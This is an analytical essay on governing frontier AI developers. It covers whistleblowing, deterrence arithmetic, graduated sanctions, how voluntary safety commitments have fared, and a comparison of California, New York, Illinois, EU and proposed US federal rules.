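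Whistleblowers can reveal breaches that neither auditors nor evaluators thought to look for. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies and found that employees brought about 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Money helped employees come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% elsewhere.

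A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 1% chance of speaking up in a year, a flaw known to three people has a 3% chance of leaking that year, and a forbidden training run known to 200 has an 87% chance. This assumes that people decide independently, but a few dismissals can frighten all of them at once. Until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that required departing employees to stay silent and let the company take back stock options it had already granted. It dropped the clauses after journalists exposed them.

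Whistleblowers also need someone to report to. An agreement between developers could name a recipient outside all the companies, protect staff who contact it in good faith, and specify which technical details they may include. Without that last provision, employees can't tell whether a report would be protected or treated as a leak of trade secrets.

These checks work best together. If audits, an embedded team and whistleblowers would catch a given breach 20%, 30% and 10% of the time respectively, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 50%. That chance would be lower if the methods that deceive an auditor also deceive the embedded team.

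### How large the loss must be

A breach is deterred if the chance of detection times the loss if detected exceeds the gain. For a gain of 100, the loss must exceed 500 if the chance of detection is 20%, but only 200 if it is 50%. The loss includes any future cooperation the company forfeits, plus the gain itself (100 here) if detection cancels it.

Wrongful findings weaken deterrence because an honest company may suffer the loss too. If an honest company has a 5% chance of a wrongful finding, cheating raises its risk from 5% to 20%, or by only 15 percentage points. The loss then has to exceed about 667 to deter cheating. Besides being fair, an appeal procedure that overturns wrongful findings therefore helps with deterrence.

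Deterring companies from withholding warnings is much easier than deterring them from breaking a pause. Withholding a warning about a jailbreak might save a company $2 million in staff time and embarrassment. With a 20% chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $10 million to deter this, and exclusion from the other members' warnings could plausibly cost that much. If breaking a pause brings a lead worth $3 billion, the loss would have to exceed $15 billion at the same chance of detection, which is more than any existing voluntary body could impose.

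### Sanctions without a law

| Sanction | What the offender loses | Who bears the cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from shared information | Warnings, test data and help from other members | The remaining members, who no longer get its reports |
| Publicity | The trust of customers, recruits and officials | Whoever speaks first, who may lose access or face a lawsuit |
| Loss of contracts | Revenue | Customers, who have to change supplier |
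| Loss of insurance | Cover against large claims | The insurer, which gives up the premium |

Applying a sanction burdens the member that does it, so each member would prefer that another do it. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has an especially strong reason to stay quiet. The agreement should therefore set the consequences in advance and leave the decision to someone who won't be hurt by it, such as a panel of outsiders with fixed terms. Customers could add a right to leave to their own contracts if that panel finds a serious breach, but each should decide this separately, because an organized boycott would raise the antitrust problem again.

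Publicity works best when fixing the problem would do little harm to the company's business. OpenAI could drop its silence clauses without slowing down any of its products. Giving up a training run would do far more harm, and a company might prefer a few weeks of bad press.

A suspension can deter breaches better than expulsion if members are more willing to impose it. Suppose a company gains 10 from a breach that has a 50% chance of being detected. If expelled, the company would lose 60, but the other members would lose a useful source of warnings, so they might expel it for only one in ten detected breaches. Its expected loss would then be 3, which is less than its gain. With a two-month suspension, the company would lose 25 and the other members would be hurt much less. If they would impose it for nine in ten detected breaches, the expected loss would be 11.25, which is more than the gain.

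Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. The communities that lasted usually began with small penalties and raised them for repeated or serious offences. A small first penalty reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that somebody is watching. It also leaves someone who broke the rule by mistake with a reason to stay.

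For developers, the first step could be a private question with ten days to answer. If the answer were inadequate, the company would have to pay for an extra inspection. Next, all members would be notified and the company's access to non-urgent material would be suspended. Publication would follow, then expulsion as a last step, with stated conditions for return. The company should receive urgent warnings throughout, since cutting off a careless company would mainly help the people attacking its model.

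Graduated sanctions fail if a single breach may be enough to settle the outcome. A private question won't deter a company from secretly training a decisive model. Members could instead put money in escrow beforehand, so that nobody has to collect a penalty after a breach. With an 80% chance of detection and a gain of $3 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $3.75 billion to deter a company. Companies that raise tens of billions could conceivably deposit that much, but smaller ones would be excluded. A private penalty for failing to slow down would also be very hard to defend in an antitrust case.

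### How commitments fared

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the 2023 White House commitments, which seven companies signed first and others joined later. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company with good security can get zero if it hasn't described it publicly, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether a company with a zero had kept its promise.

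At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Twelve eventually published frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, later scored these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were stricter than what the companies had promised, so a low score doesn't by itself show a breach. Few companies specified which capabilities would make them stop development, and without that it is hard to establish that a company has broken its promise to stop.

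Disputes over whether a developer has broken its commitments have often depended on how terms are defined. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them. This dispute depended on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release.

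### Clauses that depend on a rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, saying it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had contained a similar provision, and Google DeepMind wrote that its measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

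There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, a company that holds back prevents little harm and loses customers. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure.

A policy of relaxing safeguards when a rival does is riskier if every developer has one. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year for reasons of its own. If any relaxation leads all the others to follow, each developer's chance of relaxing rises to about 23%. OpenAI's conditions, particularly the public acknowledgment, would slow this down. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether they had been met, and it might know little about the rival's real safeguards. An outside evaluator at the rival could check whether its safeguards were weaker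 before anyone responded.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and hadn't included this in its list of changes. An evaluator checking compliance should therefore compare the old and new versions of a policy as well as examine the company's conduct.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

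In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and published roadmaps for improving safety.

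Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said the science of testing was more ambiguous than it had expected in 2023, and governments had been slow to act. Some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy, especially against theft by hostile states, might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

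These are serious reasons, and the first follows the logic of the assurance game. But competition was foreseeable, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. A company without a lead is under the most pressure to cut corners. The change also made it harder for other companies to trust similar promises, including Anthropic's later offer to slow down if others did.

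Compliance with the new policy is easier to check in one way, because outsiders can examine a risk report every few months, whereas they could only have tested the old pledge in an emergency. METR reviewed one of these reports in May. In November Anthropic delayed its next training run, although no pledge required it to. The delay may reflect well on Anthropic's judgment, but a rival can't plan around restraint that Anthropic hasn't promised.

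Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, because otherwise they would write only weak ones. But he wants much stronger justification for changes made while a release is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes honor a threshold they have come to consider foolish, even when doing so hurts them. An agreement between developers could require 90 days' notice of any loosening, keep the old rule in force for models already in training, and have an outside evaluator publish an opinion before the change took effect. A company with good reasons for a change would lose some time, but it couldn't loosen the rule for a model it was about to release.

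## Deciding what the law must require of each firm

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. Companies can't repeal a law, but the first laws on frontier AI still leave them a lot of freedom. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework. The developer can also rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text of the law in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

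### The laws already passed

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must follow their frameworks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require an audit. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but apparently they don't have to involve any.

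Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

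New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The final version also lacks the audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act still charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them, and a new state office can write more detailed rules.

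DLA Piper (2026) found that Illinois generally chose the stronger provision where the other two laws differed. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement. The audit checks compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully.

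The EU AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce their risks. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, though the Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or order its recall from the European market, and since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers.

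### The bills and plans

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with a company's size. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and very large ones would also need to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organization. The verifier would judge whether the company was controlling catastrophic risk well enough, and could see unredacted records at any time.

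If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

In return, the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Trahan's redraft, outlined on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the redraft would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors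 will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes independent evaluation, government power to block dangerous releases, and fines tied to global revenue. A draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress puts more limits on blocking. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue the order first and the company could challenge it afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval is a better safeguard against political favouritism, but a model could do a lot of damage while the court considers the request.

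Australia's plan would require security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, published frameworks and rapid incident reports. Piper Alderman notes that the government hasn't decided which companies to cover, how large the penalties should be or whether directors could be personally liable.

California may also go further. On 18 November the governor released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design successor models.

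| Rule | Scope | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Main duties above $500 million revenue | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Main duties above $500 million revenue | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
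| EU AI Act, in force | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | No yearly audit; the Commission can evaluate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Over 10²⁶ operations. Over three years, large: above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Yearly for large developers; also a licensed verifier for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
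| Australia's plan | Undecided | Independent evaluation | Undecided |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations, and above $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | At least one independent evaluator | Tied to global revenue; rises with repetition |

### What the fines could deter

The table assumes a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. The last column shows the largest gain each fine could outweigh if the developer had a 50% chance of being caught and kept the gain either way.

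| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it | Gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 13 minutes | $500,000 |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 39 minutes | $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 20 hours | $45 million |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order for 90 days | $900 million | 8 days | $450 million |
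| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days | $600 million |

The state fines could persuade a company to publish a document on time, but not to give up anything valuable. Suppose an audit in Illinois costs $2 million. The first fine for skipping it is only $1 million, so skipping it could save money even though the state would easily notice. The European fine could make it unprofitable to cut a $300 million testing program. None of these fines would outweigh a three-month lead worth $3 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, deterring a breach worth that much would take a fine of more than $6 billion, or 15% of this company's revenue. Neither Australia nor Anthropic's June proposal specifies an amount to compare with this.

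The deterrent effect is somewhat larger than the table shows, because a prosecutor might find several violations, a lawsuit can expose embarrassing emails, and managers may prefer to obey the law. But for a large breach, an order to stop a model is a better remedy than a fine because it can remove the gain, and SB 53 provides no power to issue one.

Personal penalties can also deter people whose company could easily pay a fine. Willful violations of a FRONTIER Act emergency order would be criminal. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a much stricter bill from Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had made safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. That might deter an executive, but a prosecutor would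 still need evidence of what happened inside the company.

### Interaction governance and direct regulation on five tests

| Test | Interaction governance | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Members can change terms quickly if they agree | Slow to pass; faster to update if an agency can write rules |
| Private knowledge | Developers can share what only they know | Officials need to know what to ask for |
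| Unwilling companies | Covers only those that join | Covers every company within the law's scope |
| Public accountability | Weak when members keep terms and results secret | Elected lawmakers, published rules and courts |
| Resistance to defection | Good if breaches are visible and members need each other | Depends on detection, penalties and power to stop |

Voluntary arrangements aren't always faster than legislation. California took less than nine months to pass SB 53, while the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent a year preparing its information-sharing agreement. Congress can be slower. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and quoted Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow".

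Some laws are also easier to update than others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill would require an official to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, but the official could only raise the computing threshold, not lower it. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing power, that developer could fall outside the law.

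The clearest advantage of direct regulation is that it can reach unwilling companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway. A company that refuses to join the FMF would still find it hard to avoid customers in California, New York and Illinois. A developer that works abroad and has no customers in those states is much harder to reach.

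The public has more control over laws than over private agreements, but it may not see how well the laws work. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Only the attorney general can enforce its safety duties, so a resident who thinks a developer has broken its framework can't sue under it. Illinois can at least publish a list of compliant developers.

### The best case for each approach

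The case for interaction governance has four premises:

1. Some dangers, such as a jailbreak that works on several models, cross company lines, so no developer can deal with them alone.
2. Developers usually learn about these dangers before governments do.
3. They share more when a warning doesn't automatically expose them to punishment.
4. They expect to need each other again, so most will keep their side of the arrangement.

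If these are true, an arrangement among developers will often reduce the danger sooner than separate duties would.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Repeated dealings can sustain a regular exchange of warnings, but they won't stop a company from secretly taking a lead so large that it no longer needs the others. Companies can also fail to keep promises when less is at stake. In passing SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A legislature has a reason to emphasize the problem it wants to solve, but the low scores that researchers later gave published frameworks support its finding.

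The case for direct regulation also has four premises:

1. A frontier model can seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Its developer doesn't bear the full cost of that harm, so it may spend too little on preventing it.
3. A public authority can define adequate precautions and check whether a company has taken them.
4. The authority can make breaking the rules cost more than following them.

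It follows that the law should set duties for every developer, whether or not its rivals cooperate.

Low fines undermine the fourth premise, but lawmakers can raise them. The third premise has a more fundamental problem. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, and that early rules might have missed the most important risks. He now supports binding rules because he thinks the risks have become much clearer. But a regulator can know that a risk exists without knowing how large it is.

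Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model's benefits were worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model would pass only if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.2%. No existing test can reliably tell a 0.1% chance, which would pass, from a 0.3% chance, which would fail. An authority can more confidently require things it can observe, such as completed tests, secure systems and prompt reports.

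### Laws that build the channel

A law can combine the approaches by requiring a channel to exist and leaving its technical details to people who can revise them more easily.

**Compulsory access for approved verifiers.** California recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan would require independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release the models it covers. The plan would also require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers rather than writing one testing method into law.

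Competition among verifiers could improve the tests, but a developer might hire the most lenient one. To deter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to control catastrophic risk adequately. The verifier can defend itself by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This encourages verifiers to report problems, but a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years if no disaster exposed its mistakes. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and recheck a sample of their work.

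Under the bill, an urgent warning also goes only to the government. The law should let a verifier warn other developers that use the same faulty test environment.

**A licensed standards body.** As with FINRA, a law could require frontier developers to join the planned Standards Authority and give a public agency power to approve or reject its rules. The agency would need enough experts to notice when a rule mainly protected the largest members, or it could give such rules legal force.

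**Protected reporting.** SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators or other developers, so an employee who warns an embedded evaluator has to rely on other laws or the company's promises. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list and specify what technical information an employee may give them. When a company makes a report, the law could protect the report but not the underlying facts.

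SB 53 already begins to set a legal minimum for voluntary standards. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry standards into their frameworks, and the attorney general can fine them for not following those frameworks. If a company wrote into its framework that it would warn other developers within two days of confirming a serious flaw, that promise would arguably become enforceable. But this gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A better law would set minimum terms that companies couldn't leave out, and let the industry add stricter ones.

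### Four questions for each channel

A designer can use four questions to decide how much law a channel needs:

1. **Does it enforce itself?** If each company gains by continuing to take part, the law should mainly remove obstacles. If not, the arrangement needs a penalty that someone is willing and able to impose.
2. **Can anyone see a breach?** If not, records and access have to come before larger fines.
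3. **Can an outsider wreck it?** If one company's refusal destroys most of the benefit, the duty should apply to every company the law can reach.
4. **Is delay tolerable?** If harm may come before a law does, developers should start with a temporary arrangement. If there is time, lawmakers can consult more widely before fixing the rules.

An arrangement in which companies warn each other about jailbreaks largely enforces itself, because a company that warns others today may need their warnings next month. But it is hard to tell when a company is withholding a warning, since it may simply have found nothing. The law could require each developer to keep a dated list of serious flaws and have an auditor check later whether the developer had shared them. Companies wouldn't have to send every jailbreak to a regulator.

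Developers that stay out of the exchange do limited damage to it, since the members still fix their own models. But for the most dangerous jailbreaks, an attacker may need only one unrepaired model. If four of five developers block a request for help with a pathogen, the attacker can use the fifth. The law should therefore require every frontier developer to receive urgent warnings and deal with serious flaws, even if membership of the exchange stays voluntary. Attackers can use a jailbreak within hours, so companies should keep exchanging warnings now and, where the law is unclear, seek narrow protection for doing so.

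A pacing agreement, by contrast, enforces itself only if every company considers the danger serious and trusts the others. Outsiders can't easily see a breach, and one capable developer that refuses to slow down can take the lead from the rest. A durable agreement therefore needs legal duties on each developer, with compulsory access for evaluators and power to stop forbidden work. It shouldn't depend on fines alone.

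The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders wouldn't be enough, because they target a model that poses an imminent catastrophe, while a pacing rule is supposed to act earlier. California's proposed cap on AI that designs its successors and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggested in November are closer to what is needed. But a state or national limit would leave some foreign developers free to continue, so the government would have to regularly review how far ahead those developers were and seek a matching limit abroad.

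Waiting for the law is also risky. If Congress passed something like the July version of the FRONTIER Act in June 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due that December, and existing large developers would have until June 2028 to hire their first auditors. In September 2026 Amodei feared a disaster within 6 to 12 months, which is before either deadline. Until a law takes effect, each developer can choose on its own to delay its riskiest work, admit evaluators and publish the conditions under which it will continue. These steps are weaker than a common limit, but they could start immediately, and the evaluators' records would help lawmakers set the legal limit.
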